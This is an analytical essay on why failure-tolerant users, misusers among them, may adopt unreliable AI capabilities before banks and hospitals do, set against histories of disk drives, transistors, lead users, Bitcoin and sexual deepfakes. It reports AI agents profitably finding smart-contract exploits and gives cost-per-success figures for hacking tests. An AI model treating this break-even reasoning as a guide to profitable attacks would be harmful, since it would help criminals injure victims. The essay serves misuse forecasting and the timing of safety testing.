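# Who adopts unreliable AI first, and what that says about the timing of misuse

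## The claim, and how the cost of failure sets a reliability requirement

AI systems that hold conversations, write programs and operate other software may fail at a task they did well the day before. How much this matters depends on the user. A swindler who has an AI system write to ten thousand strangers can ignore those who never answer, since one reply that ends in a bank transfer may pay for the whole mailing. A hospital that uses an AI system to work out drug doses for ten thousand patients needs it to be much more reliable, because any wrong dose could harm a patient.

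This difference implies that users who can tolerate failure should adopt a new AI ability before users who cannot. If many misusers (people or groups who use AI to harm others or break the law) can tolerate failure, harmful use should begin while the ability is still too unreliable for banks and hospitals. Anyone who waited for commercial success to show that an ability was real would then be looking too late. The claim therefore affects how early companies and governments should test AI models for dangerous abilities, and how low a success rate should worry them.

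### Capability and reliability

When people say an AI system "works", they may mean its capability, which is what it can do at least sometimes, or its reliability, which is how often it succeeds over repeated attempts at a task under the conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows this distinction from aviation and nuclear engineering, and points out that a highly capable system can be unreliable while a weaker one can be reliable within its limits.

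Researchers have a measure for each. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the good program out of a heap of bad ones. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in customer service, introduced a counterpart called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

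pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At a success rate of 2%, a hundred independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A process of a hundred steps that must all go right finishes only 37% of the time, even when each step succeeds 99% of the time. So a system that fails 98% of the time can be more useful to someone who needs one success than a system that fails 1% of the time is to someone who needs a hundred in a row. The same system can also be reliable enough for one use and not for another. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that rebooks flights with 70% success. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding for three customers in a row.

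Testers estimate both figures from a batch of runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model six times, then calculated the share of possible sets of four runs with at least one right answer (pass@4) and the share with four right answers (pass^4). A model that gets five of the six runs right scores 83% on a single attempt, 100% on pass@4 and 33% on pass^4. The questions are easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Over four attempts at each of the four variants, they always got at least one right, but they got all sixteen right in only 85.8% of families on average.

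The gap is much wider on office work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, twenty times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and succeeded all twenty times on 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a far smaller model that anyone can download, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%. The small model is nearly good enough for a person who needs one success and can recognise it, but far too unreliable for a firm that wants it to handle refunds.

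The gap widens further when an agent's tools are unreliable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made the software tools that agents depend on fail at random, up to 60% of the time. The chance of at least one success in three attempts hardly changed, but the chance of succeeding all three times dropped sharply. Nearly all of the harm therefore falls on users who need consistent results.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose. They score steadiness separately from accuracy, so their result does not rule out a rise in success rates. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, gives a more hopeful example. Over ten attempts, the two curves for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stay close together, while those for two weaker models diverge widely. On some tasks, at least,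 a strong model either solves a given problem nearly every time or almost never does.

### The break-even success rate

How reliable must a system be before a given user gains from it? Suppose that a successful attempt brings the user a gain B, that a failed one costs L, and that every attempt costs c whatever happens. L is the failure cost, and it covers liability, lost trust, detection and arrest as well as money. At a success rate p, the average result of one attempt is

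pB − (1 − p)L − c

and this is above zero when

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the user's reliability requirement, the lowest success rate at which using the system is worthwhile. This requirement can differ widely between users, as three examples show. The figures are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

| User | Gain from a success (B) | Cost of a failure (L) | Cost per attempt (c) | Break-even success rate |
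|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swindler writing to strangers | $1,000 | near 0 | $0.10 | 0.01% |
| Intruder whose failure exposes his methods | $1 million | $50,000 | negligible | about 5% |
| Bank automating payments | $5 | $500 | $0.10 | about 99% |

The swindler breaks even at one success in ten thousand. The bank saves a few dollars of staff time on each payment but loses a hundred times as much on each one that goes astray, so one failure cancels the gain from a hundred successes. The intruder loses the most money per failure, but he needs far less reliability than the bank because he gains even more from a success. When c is small, the required reliability depends only on the ratio of L to B.

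Physicians know this formula as the Pauker–Kassirer threshold, a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit to a sick patient and H is the harm to a healthy one. With H written as L, this is the break-even rate for attempts that cost nothing. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold and uses the same rule to set exam penalties for AI models. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one.

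When failure costs nothing, the requirement falls to c/B, so the average cost of a success, c/p, must be less than the success brings in. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calls this the expected cost per success and measures it in tests of hacking ability. One model solved a problem involving a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, which at $3.81 a run comes to $224 per success. In a harder exercise, the model had to move through a network and exploit a recently published flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $965 per success. Neither sum would stop a criminal who expected to earn several thousand dollars.

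In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI agents succeeded at almost exactly the rate needed to break even. The agents looked for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, checked 2,849 recent contracts for roughly $3,476 and found two previously unknown flaws. Those flaws were worth $3,694 in simulated theft, according to the passage quoted by Schneier (2025) in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*. At $1.22 per contract and an average haul of $1,847, the agents had to succeed on 0.066% of contracts to break even, and they succeeded on 0.070%. They made a profit of about $109 per theft despite failing on more than 99.9% of their targets. Because the thefts were simulated, these figures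 don't account for the risk of arrest.

Real intruders do run risks, and how much a failure harms them varies with the target. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a failed attack does the attacker little harm unless it alerts the defenders and exposes techniques or infrastructure he needs for the next one. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may also have to break in repeatedly as the defenders expel him. He needs only one success in many tries to get in (pass@k), but something closer to success on every try to remain (pass^k). Security researchers have argued, as in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), that attackers tolerate errors better than defenders. Their argument is strongest when the attacker only wants to get in somewhere, once.

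### When the user can check first

So far every bad output has done its damage. Often, though, someone can look at the output before relying on it. If a check costs v and catches every bad output, the user pays c + v on each attempt and never pays L, and the requirement falls to

(c + v) / B

For the bank, a perfect check costing $1 per payment would lower the break-even rate from 99% to 22%. Checking output in this way lets some legitimate users adopt unreliable AI early. Rabanser and colleagues say that AI coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone.

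Checking must cost less than the system saves. If each check cost $4.90 or more, the bank would gain nothing even from a system that never failed. Much professional work is similarly expensive to check. To verify a legal opinion properly, a lawyer may have to redo most of the research. Checking also stops being worthwhile once failures are so rare that the cost of a check, v, exceeds the expected loss from not checking, (1 − p)L. With a $1 check and a $500 loss, the bank should keep checking until fewer than one payment in 500 goes wrong.

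Misusers often don't have to check an AI's output themselves, because they can use it and see whether it works. A scammer can tell that a message was persuasive when a stranger replies, and an intruder can run a program and see whether it gets in. Where no such signal exists, a rare success is hard to use. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes an experiment that drew 10,000 answers from a model for each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, only a few answers were right, and a person who could not tell which ones would have gained nothing from the extra attempts.

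Real checks also let some bad outputs through, and making more attempts does not fix this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. Repeated attempts cannot lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing the user buys. When each false success carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models also produced more false successes, which makes it harder to make up for a poor model by trying more times.

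The break-even rate can take this into account. If a share f of bad outputs escapes the check, the requirement becomes

(fL + c + v) / (B + fL)

If the bank's $1 check misses one in twenty errors, the bank's reliability requirement rises from 22% to 87%. The swindler's requirement would barely change, because the swindler's L is near zero. Imperfect checking therefore restores much of the gap between the two that perfect checking removes.

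### Where the formula is too simple

The success rate p must be the user's own rate on their own tasks, so a bank and a swindler cannot both take their p from the same published table. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a benchmark score doesn't measure this rate, because two people may use the same model for quite different work. One of its examples is GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another.

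Repeated attempts at a task are also not independent. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), models filled in audit papers for made-up companies, attempting each task eight times. The best model passed in 69% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have passed all eight on about 5% of the tasks, but it did so on 44%, probably because it nearly always manages some papers and nearly always fails others. A careful business benefits from this pattern because it can find out which jobs the system does dependably and give it only those, but retries become less useful. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of attempts in the tests by Li and colleagues. With independent attempts, it should have solved practically every task at least once in twenty tries, but it failed all twenty on about 11% of them. Someone who has failed many times on one target therefore does better to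 move to another. A swindler can do this, but an intruder who wants one particular company's files cannot.

Success rates also fall as potential victims hear about a trick and banks put up warnings. Suppose a swindle's success rate starts at five times what the swindler needs to break even, and halves every three months. The swindle stops being profitable after about seven months, even though the AI system works as well as it did at the start. This happens sooner when other swindlers take up the same method.

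Arrest is the most serious omission, because a low success rate means many failures. If the swindler in the table has a one in 10,000 chance of arrest on each failed attempt, and an arrest is valued at $200,000, his failure cost is $20 instead of nothing. His reliability requirement then rises from 0.01% to about 2%. If he went ahead at a success rate of 0.01%, he would have a 63% chance of at least one arrest in the 10,000 attempts that a success takes on average. The chance of arrest per attempt may well rise over time too, as complaints accumulate and investigators connect them. The very low requirements that the claim relies on exist only where failures leave no trace.

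Finally, the formula compares using the system with doing nothing. A swindler who already makes a living from copied letters would compare the AI system with the letters, and a cheap method that works is hard to displace. People also misjudge their odds. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the medical threshold has seen little use in clinics, because it implies treating at probabilities implausibly far from those at which doctors actually treat. A break-even rate is therefore better evidence of when use would be worthwhile than of when anyone will start.

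### What would have to be true

The claim about timing contains three statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One premise is that users with lower reliability requirements adopt AI earlier. This has some broad support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, links a large increase in commercial deployment to improved reliability, and adds that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical uses require. But price, skill, law and habit also affect adoption. If a cautious industry with money and engineers regularly adopts a capability before careless users do, the premise is wrong, or at least too weak to support the claim.

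The claim also assumes that many misusers have low reliability requirements. Whether they do depends on how much they lose when an attempt fails in their particular line of crime, and the swindler and the intruder in the table already differ by a factor of five hundred. A misuser who gets few attempts, or who faces prison after a single mistake, may need more reliability than many honest businesses do.

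The last claim is that misuse comes first by a margin long enough for someone to notice and act. This does not follow from the other two. Some legitimate users also have low reliability requirements, and more do when outputs are easy to check. A wide gap between two requirements can also amount to very little time if models improve quickly, so estimating the margin requires converting success rates into months.

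### Which date counts as adoption

Measuring that margin requires two dates, and there are several candidates for each. The first documented use is the earliest case on record. Sustained use begins when people keep returning to a capability because they find it useful. Use at scale begins when the capability accounts for a substantial part of some activity, such as payment fraud or banks' payment processing.

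First uses are the easiest to find but the least informative, because someone may try a tool once out of curiosity and give it up. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) argues that people who misuse faked images and sound may stop if they believe the return is low or if they cannot tell whether a new tool is helping them. Sustained use is better evidence that the user has passed break-even. A laboratory demonstration such as Anthropic's smart-contract experiment counts as neither, since it establishes a capability that no one has yet used against a victim.

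The choice of which stages to compare can change the answer a great deal. In an invented example, the first fraud using a new capability comes to light in month 0, gangs use the capability steadily from month 12, and such fraud becomes common in month 30. Banks first try the capability in month 6, use it steadily from month 24, and use it everywhere from month 36. Misuse leads by 6 months if we compare first use, by 12 months if we compare steady use, and by 36 months if we compare the first fraud with the banks' general adoption.

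From here on, the misuse lead means the time from sustained misuse of a capability to its broad legitimate use. It is negative if legitimate use comes first. In the invented history it is 24 months. The definition uses these two stages because sustained misuse already does harm, and once legitimate use is broad, hardly anybody still doubts that the capability is real. This somewhat favors the claim, because it compares an earlier stage of misuse with a later stage of legitimate use. Comparing the same stage on both sides is a stricter test where the records allow it.

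The records are biased in both directions. Businesses announce their trials, sometimes before much has happened, while criminals hide theirs, and a fraud may become public only when a victim complains or a case comes to court. This makes misuse look later than it was. But journalists and security firms have good reason to publicise a single striking crime and none to report that a bank's clerks have quietly been using the same technology for a year, which makes misuse look earlier relative to legitimate use.

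## Disk drives, transistor radios and lead users: who adopted earlier technologies first

Business scholars have argued since the 1990s about a version of the idea that undemanding users adopt a technology first. They can study technologies whose adoption is already complete, with sales figures and dates for every group of buyers.

Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, distinguished two kinds of technical change in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A sustaining innovation improves a product in the way its existing customers want. A disruptive innovation makes the product worse in that way but adds something else, such as small size, a low price or convenience, that matters mainly to people outside the existing market. Established customers reject it at first, but it improves while selling to these outsiders and may become good enough for the established customers too.

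Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, say such a product can start either at the bottom of an existing market, among customers who find the standard product better than they need, or among people who had no such product. Xerox, for example, built its photocopiers for large corporations and priced them accordingly. School librarians and organisers of bowling leagues made do with carbon paper until cheap personal copiers appeared in the late 1970s.

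### The disk-drive sequence

Christensen developed the theory by studying the hard disk drive industry, which changed fast enough to show the same process several times. He collected the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. Until the mid-1970s, nearly all drives had 14-inch disks and went into mainframes, the large central computers of big organisations. Each of the smaller drives in the table held far less data than the established buyers wanted, and sold first to makers of a smaller kind of computer.

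| Drive | First introduced | Early capacity | First main buyers | What established buyers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch | 1978–80 | 10–40 MB | Minicomputer makers | 300–400 MB, for mainframes |
| 5.25-inch | 1980 | 5–10 MB | Desktop computer makers | 40–60 MB, for minicomputers |
| 3.5-inch | 1984 | 20 MB | Makers of portable computers | 40–60 MB, for desktop computers |

According to Christensen's figures for 1981, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB, found data in 30 milliseconds and cost $50 per megabyte. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB, took 160 milliseconds and cost $200 per megabyte. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, filled about a quarter of the space and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, but desktop computers had little room for anything larger. Nobody knew in 1980 that many people would want a hard drive in a desktop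 computer, and the first manufacturers of 5.25-inch drives sold them to whoever would buy.

How long the established buyers held out depended on two growth rates. The capacity of 5.25-inch drives rose by about 50% a year, while the capacity that minicomputer users demanded rose by about 25%. Suppose a new product starts with performance C, the established buyers demand D, and these grow at yearly rates g and d. The product becomes acceptable after

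T = ln(D/C) / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + d)] years

At these rates, drives that started at 10 MB would take about seven and a half years to satisfy buyers who initially wanted 40 MB. If those buyers' demands did not grow, it would take less than three and a half years. The 3.5-inch drive started closer to the capacity that desktop buyers wanted and reached it in 1988, four years after the drive first appeared.

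A similar calculation converts a gap in reliability into a length of time. If a system fails 30% of the time and a bank can accept only 1%, the failure rate must fall by a factor of thirty before the bank will use it. If the rate halves every year, the bank will wait nearly five years. If it halves every four months, the bank will wait about twenty months, and anyone hoping to react to early misuse will have a third as much time.

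Manufacturers were slow too, because they listened to their customers. Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, showed working 3.5-inch prototypes to buyers in early 1985. These buyers made or sold desktop computers and wanted more capacity, so they showed little interest. Seagate cancelled the project. By the time it shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth. The customers had been honest about what they wanted, but their answers were a poor guide to whether smaller drives would sell.

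The main customers adopt a new product first when they want what it offers. In 1989, when a newcomer called Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive, laptop makers were already buying 3.5-inch drives and wanted something lighter. Conner Peripherals, which already supplied them, had 95% of the market for 2.5-inch drives by the end of 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt the year after. Christensen therefore classes the 2.5-inch drive as a sustaining innovation, although it held less data than the drive it replaced.

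Disk drives are good evidence that adoption follows what each buyer needs, but they are a limited parallel for unreliable AI because they provide little evidence about tolerance of failure. The small drives held less data, but Christensen doesn't suggest that they failed more often. Conner's 3.5-inch drives were much more rugged than larger ones, which is partly why laptop makers accepted a higher cost per megabyte. These buyers didn't need much capacity, but they did need drives that were light and could withstand shocks.

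### Transistors, and buyers who paid for reliability

Early transistors are a closer match, because they were noisy, sensitive to heat and uneven in quality. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. At the end of 1952, Sonotone released a hearing aid that was one of the first consumer products to contain one. It had a single transistor and two vacuum tubes. Tubes drained batteries quickly, and people who wore hearing aids all day had to buy and carry those batteries. The hearing aid cost more than $200, so its buyers were not at the bottom of the market. They accepted an immature component because it solved a problem they had every day.

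Hearing aids needed quiet transistors, so Raytheon, a large supplier, tested its output and kept the quietest ones for them. From 1953 it sold many of the rejects to hobbyists under the name CK722. A hobbyist who got a bad one lost a few dollars and an evening. Sorting the output let hearing aid makers, who needed more reliable transistors, buy them at the same time as hobbyists or slightly before.

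The Regency TR-1, the first transistor radio on general sale, appeared in the United States in late 1954 at $49.95, and Sony followed in Japan in 1955. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues' *Disruptive Innovation* (2018) attributes Sony's success to its choice of customer. The American manufacturer RCA tried to use transistors in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes, where they had to compete with a mature technology. Sony sold pocket radios to teenagers, whose alternative was no radio at all. As transistors improved, Sony put them into televisions and threatened RCA in its own market.

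The first customer for integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, was the US government. It bought practically all American output in 1962, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, and still bought more than a third in 1968, according to Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). A guidance computer that fails in flight can ruin a mission, so the government needed far more reliability than a teenager with a radio. But it gained so much from saving weight that it paid high prices and financed the testing. A user who needs reliability can therefore be the first to adopt a technology if they have enough money to pay for making it reliable.

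### Adner's functional threshold

The strategy scholar Ron Adner turned this kind of history into a model of demand in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). Each buyer in the model has a functional threshold, the lowest performance that makes the product useful to that buyer, whatever its price. Once a product passes the threshold, the buyer weighs further performance against price, and each extra unit of performance adds less value than the one before.

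An invented example shows how this produces disruption. Suppose desktop users need a drive of at least 10 MB and minicomputer users need at least 40 MB. A cheap 10 MB drive sells only to desktop users. Once it improves to 40 MB, minicomputer users can consider it too. By then the expensive drive they normally buy may hold 200 MB, but they have little use for the extra 160 MB and would rather save the money. They switch to the cheap drive, even though it is still worse, because it is now good enough for them.

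Whether this happens depends on what Adner calls "preference overlap", the extent to which one group values what another values. If there is little overlap, each product keeps its own market. If the overlap is large and runs both ways, the two products compete for both groups. Disruption needs a lopsided overlap, in which the cheap product can win the demanding buyers but the expensive product has little to offer the others. Christensen and colleagues take the model, with Adner's later work, as the missing explanation of why newcomers keep moving into better markets while established firms retreat, both going where profits are higher.

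Adner's threshold is the formal counterpart of a reliability requirement, except that Adner takes each buyer's threshold as given, whereas a reliability requirement can change, for example when outputs become easier to check.

The second difference is that greater reliability may stay valuable above the threshold, whereas extra megabytes lose their value once a buyer has plenty. For the bank described earlier, an improvement in reliability from 99% to 99.9% is worth about $4.55 per payment, nearly as much as the $5 that a successful payment brings in. The bank will therefore keep paying for more reliability long after a system has met its minimum, and it may not choose a cheap system that only just passes. This would delay broad legitimate use past the date when a system first meets the requirement.

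### What experts said about 77 of the theory's own cases

For years, few researchers tested Christensen's theory on industries he had not chosen, and those who did could not confirm it, according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). Christensen answered that statistical measures were too crude and that detailed histories would support his theory. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested that claim in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They listed the 77 examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, and asked at least one expert on each what had happened.

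King counts 82 experts, more than half of them academics. The rest had written histories of the industries, analyzed them for investors or worked in them. The interviewers mentioned disruption only at the end, so that respondents would not fit their memories to the theory. When two experts on a case disagreed, the researchers counted the answer that favored Christensen. The sample also favored him, because he and his coauthor had picked the cases as illustrations of the theory.

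Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives the count for each of the four elements that King and Baatartogtokh took from the books:

| Element of the theory | Cases, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |

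Only seven cases had all four elements. The weak point is the claim that established firms overshoot, giving customers more than they can use. When asked whether surgeons had overshot their patients' needs before keyhole surgery arrived, a medical expert asked whether that would mean "too little risk of death?" The answer fits the bank's arithmetic, since people rarely have too much reliability when failure has serious consequences.

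King and Baatartogtokh also found failed forecasts. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray methods and magnetic resonance improved faster, and ultrasound remained limited to special uses such as prenatal care. Christensen had warned in 1995 that manufacturers were neglecting the 1.8-inch disk drive, whose largest early market was portable heart monitors. Newcomers held 98% of the drive's sales by 1995, as the theory would suggest, but it never took over the computer market, and manufacturers eventually stopped making it.

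Christensen, Raynor and McDonald replied that both critics and admirers used the theory too loosely. They describe disruption as a process that may take decades and may fail, so they don't count the many internet retailers that started on a disruptive path in the late 1990s and went under as evidence against the theory. They also say Uber did not disrupt the taxi business, because it began by offering ordinary taxi customers a better service. They classify Apple's iPhone, which Christensen had predicted would fail, as an improvement in the phone market and a disruption of laptops. King regards such reclassification as a way of explaining failed predictions after the fact, and it does make the theory harder to refute.

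The 2018 review cites some evidence that the theory can predict outcomes. An earlier book by Christensen and colleagues made forecasts about six industries, of which four came true. In another test, researchers who did not know the outcomes used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures inside the chipmaker Intel would survive, and did better than chance. Business students also got better at picking the survivors after learning the basics of the theory. The review acknowledges that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of disruption.

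Most of this dispute is about whether large companies fall, which matters little for the timing of misuse. The claim about misuse depends only on less demanding users buying first while others wait. King and Baatartogtokh did not ask in their survey who the first customers were, so their results neither support nor weaken that claim. But the failed forecasts are relevant to misuse, because a technology can succeed among its first users and never become good enough for the rest, as the 1.8-inch drive did. Regular criminal use of an AI capability would therefore show that it is useful to criminals, but not that banks will adopt it later.

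### Lead users

A second line of research looks for early adopters at the demanding end of the market. Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people who invent or rebuild products because they cannot buy what they need. His *Lead Users* (1986) defines lead users as those who already have a strong need that most of the market will have months or years later, and who stand to gain a great deal from meeting it.

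Von Hippel was trying to solve the market research problem that ordinary customers judge unfamiliar products badly. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) connects this with psychological experiments in which people who had just used an object in the usual way found it harder to think of a new use for it. Seagate's customers had the same difficulty with small disk drives. Lead users don't have to imagine the need for a new product, because they already have the need it would meet.

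Urban and von Hippel, in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (1988), tried the method on software for designing printed circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users and sorted them by how advanced their needs were and how much they would gain from better software. They classified a little over a quarter as lead users. Of these, 87% had built their own design systems, compared with 1% of the others, but the researchers had treated building a system as one of the signs of a lead user, so the gap is partly a result of how they sorted the users. A more telling difference is that the lead users had begun designing with computers in 1973 on average, and the others in 1980.

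The researchers then had a few lead users sketch a better system and showed the design to a wider group. About four in five preferred it to the alternatives, including the best product on sale, and it remained the top choice even at twice the price. By then, the need that had motivated the lead users was widespread.

Later studies found similar users elsewhere. Morrison, Roberts and von Hippel (2000), in *Determinants of User Innovation and Innovation Sharing in a Local Market*, surveyed 102 Australian libraries with computerised catalogues and found that 26% had modified the software themselves. These libraries tended to have needs earlier than other libraries did and to have their own technical staff. Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, reviews the evidence and concludes that users, both firms and individuals, often develop and modify products.

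The largest claim about the commercial value of lead users' ideas comes from 3M. Lilien, Morrison and colleagues (2002) compared five product ideas that the company had developed with lead users and 42 that it had developed in its usual way. 3M's own staff forecast that the lead-user ideas would average $146 million in annual sales by their fifth year, compared with $18 million for the others. Because these were forecasts, and one optimistic estimate among only five could raise the average a good deal, the study is better evidence that lead users have valuable ideas than that those ideas sell eight times as much.

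### Which of the two describes a misuser

Disruption theory and lead-user theory describe different early adopters. The first customers for a disruptive product need little from it on the usual measure of performance, and often cannot afford or use anything better. Lead users need more than the market can supply, and accept a crude solution because no good one exists. In terms of the break-even formula, disruption theory is about buyers who lose little when a product falls short, while lead-user theory is mostly about buyers with a lot to gain.

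Users originally developed 43% of a sample of 60 innovations that scholars had identified as disruptive, so people with a strong need often build the crude version that undemanding customers later buy.

Misusers include both kinds of adopter. Swindlers resemble the buyers of cheap radios, because they will use whatever is on sale, even if it works only now and then, and don't want to build anything. Skilled intruders have much more to gain, as the circuit designers did, and may write their own tools and combine models that nobody sells for the purpose. They would start earlier than swindlers and in smaller numbers, and anyone who monitored only products on the market would miss them.

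The term "lead user" does not fit every misuser. Von Hippel's lead users matter to a manufacturer because everyone else will soon want the same thing, but most people will never want to rob a bank. The underlying ability, such as producing a convincing voice or finding flaws in software, may still become general, and honest firms can use it for their own purposes. The comparison therefore works only for capabilities that also have legitimate uses. If a capability serves only to do harm, there may be no later legitimate market and hence no misuse lead to measure.

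Lead-user theory also gives reasons to expect legitimate users to adopt early. Circuit designers and librarians were law-abiding, and they had money, technical staff and colleagues to consult. If people with strong needs adopt first, researchers and engineers should be using an unreliable capability at least as early as criminals. The theory is therefore a reason to expect some misusers to start early, but not to expect them to be ahead of everyone else.

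### Outlaw users and Bitcoin

Studies of lead users mostly describe people whom manufacturers would welcome. *Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, 2008) uses the term "outlaw innovation" for the work of users who break security measures, copy protected material or alter products against the maker's wishes, and sometimes against the law. Flowers argued that these users also produce useful innovations, and that firms respond by suing them, strengthening their own defenses or taking over what the users have made. Many of these outlaws were enthusiasts who wanted more from a product they had bought. They are evidence that legal prohibition does not stop early adoption, but they differ from people who set out to rob or injure someone.

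Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, gives a clearer sequence. The network started in January 2009, and for about two years its users were mostly programmers and hobbyists. In May 2010 one of them paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, largely to show that it could be done. Silk Road, an online market that sold mainly illegal drugs for bitcoin, opened in early 2011 and ran until the US authorities closed it in October 2013. Hobbyists thus adopted bitcoin about two years before drug dealers, who adopted it well before ordinary investors.

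For shoppers, bitcoin was worse than a credit card in almost every noticeable way. Its price swung widely, payments took time to confirm, and a lost password could mean lost money. Drug buyers put up with this because no card company would knowingly handle the purchase, and their real alternatives were cash in an envelope or a meeting with a dealer. Like Sony's teenagers, they could not get the better product. They were closer to von Hippel's lead users, who have a strong need, than to Christensen's undemanding customers.

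In *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) estimated how much Bitcoin traffic was illegal between 2009 and April 2017. Bitcoin transactions are public but don't include names, so they began with accounts they could tie to crime through police seizures, known illegal markets and addresses posted on hidden forums. To find the rest, they used one method to identify accounts that traded mainly with the known illegal ones and another to identify accounts that behaved like them. They concluded that about a quarter of users and 46% of transactions were involved in illegal activity, worth around $76 billion a year.

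The illegal share of bitcoin activity fell as mainstream interest grew, measured partly by internet searches for "bitcoin", and as criminals gained access to newer currencies that are harder to trace. The amount of illegal business did not shrink along with the share, because much of the change came from new legal users. Harm can therefore rise while the share of misuse falls.

Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found a far lower illegal share, with illegal trade, scams and gambling together making up less than 3% of volume. Their figure is a share of the value moved, in a later period when trading between exchanges dominated, while the 46% is a share of the number of transactions. Drug purchases are small and frequent, so they make up a larger share of transactions than of value. The order in which different users arrived is much less open to dispute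 than the size of the illegal share.

How long bitcoin's misuse preceded its legitimate use depends on which legitimate use is compared with the drug trade. Large numbers of ordinary people bought bitcoin to speculate during the 2017 price boom, about six years after Silk Road opened. Few of them have ever used it to pay for anything, so legitimate everyday payments in bitcoin are still not widespread.

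## Sexual deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

People used AI face-swapping for sexual misuse almost from the start, whereas Bitcoin's users were mostly hobbyists for two years before drug dealers began using it. A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which machine learning makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. The word comes from the name of a Reddit user who put actresses' faces into pornography without their consent.

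### From a Reddit forum to a paid app

People had long swapped faces by hand in photo editors, and researchers had begun to automate this by 2004–08, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). The Reddit user's program swapped faces in video. It learned to reduce pictures of two people to a shared code for pose and expression, and to rebuild each person's face from that code. When it encoded one person's face and rebuilt the other's from the result, the second person seemed to make the first one's movements. The program needed many pictures of both people, which helps explain why the early victims were celebrities.

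The user opened a forum for such videos on 2 November 2017. According to Anderson, an engineer at Stanford University, it soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made their own videos. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the code was already public. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a website where people watched such videos and discussed how to make them.

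DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019, let people with no special skill turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. The full version cost $50. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's short history. Four days after the launch, a critical article on the news site Motherboard brought so many visitors that the app's servers failed, and the developers withdrew it. It had 95,464 active users that month. Other people repackaged the software and kept distributing it, and the developers sold the business for $30,000.

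### The Deeptrace count

In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built tools to detect deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The total was almost twice what the company had found the previous December. Every person in the pornographic videos they analyzed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment.

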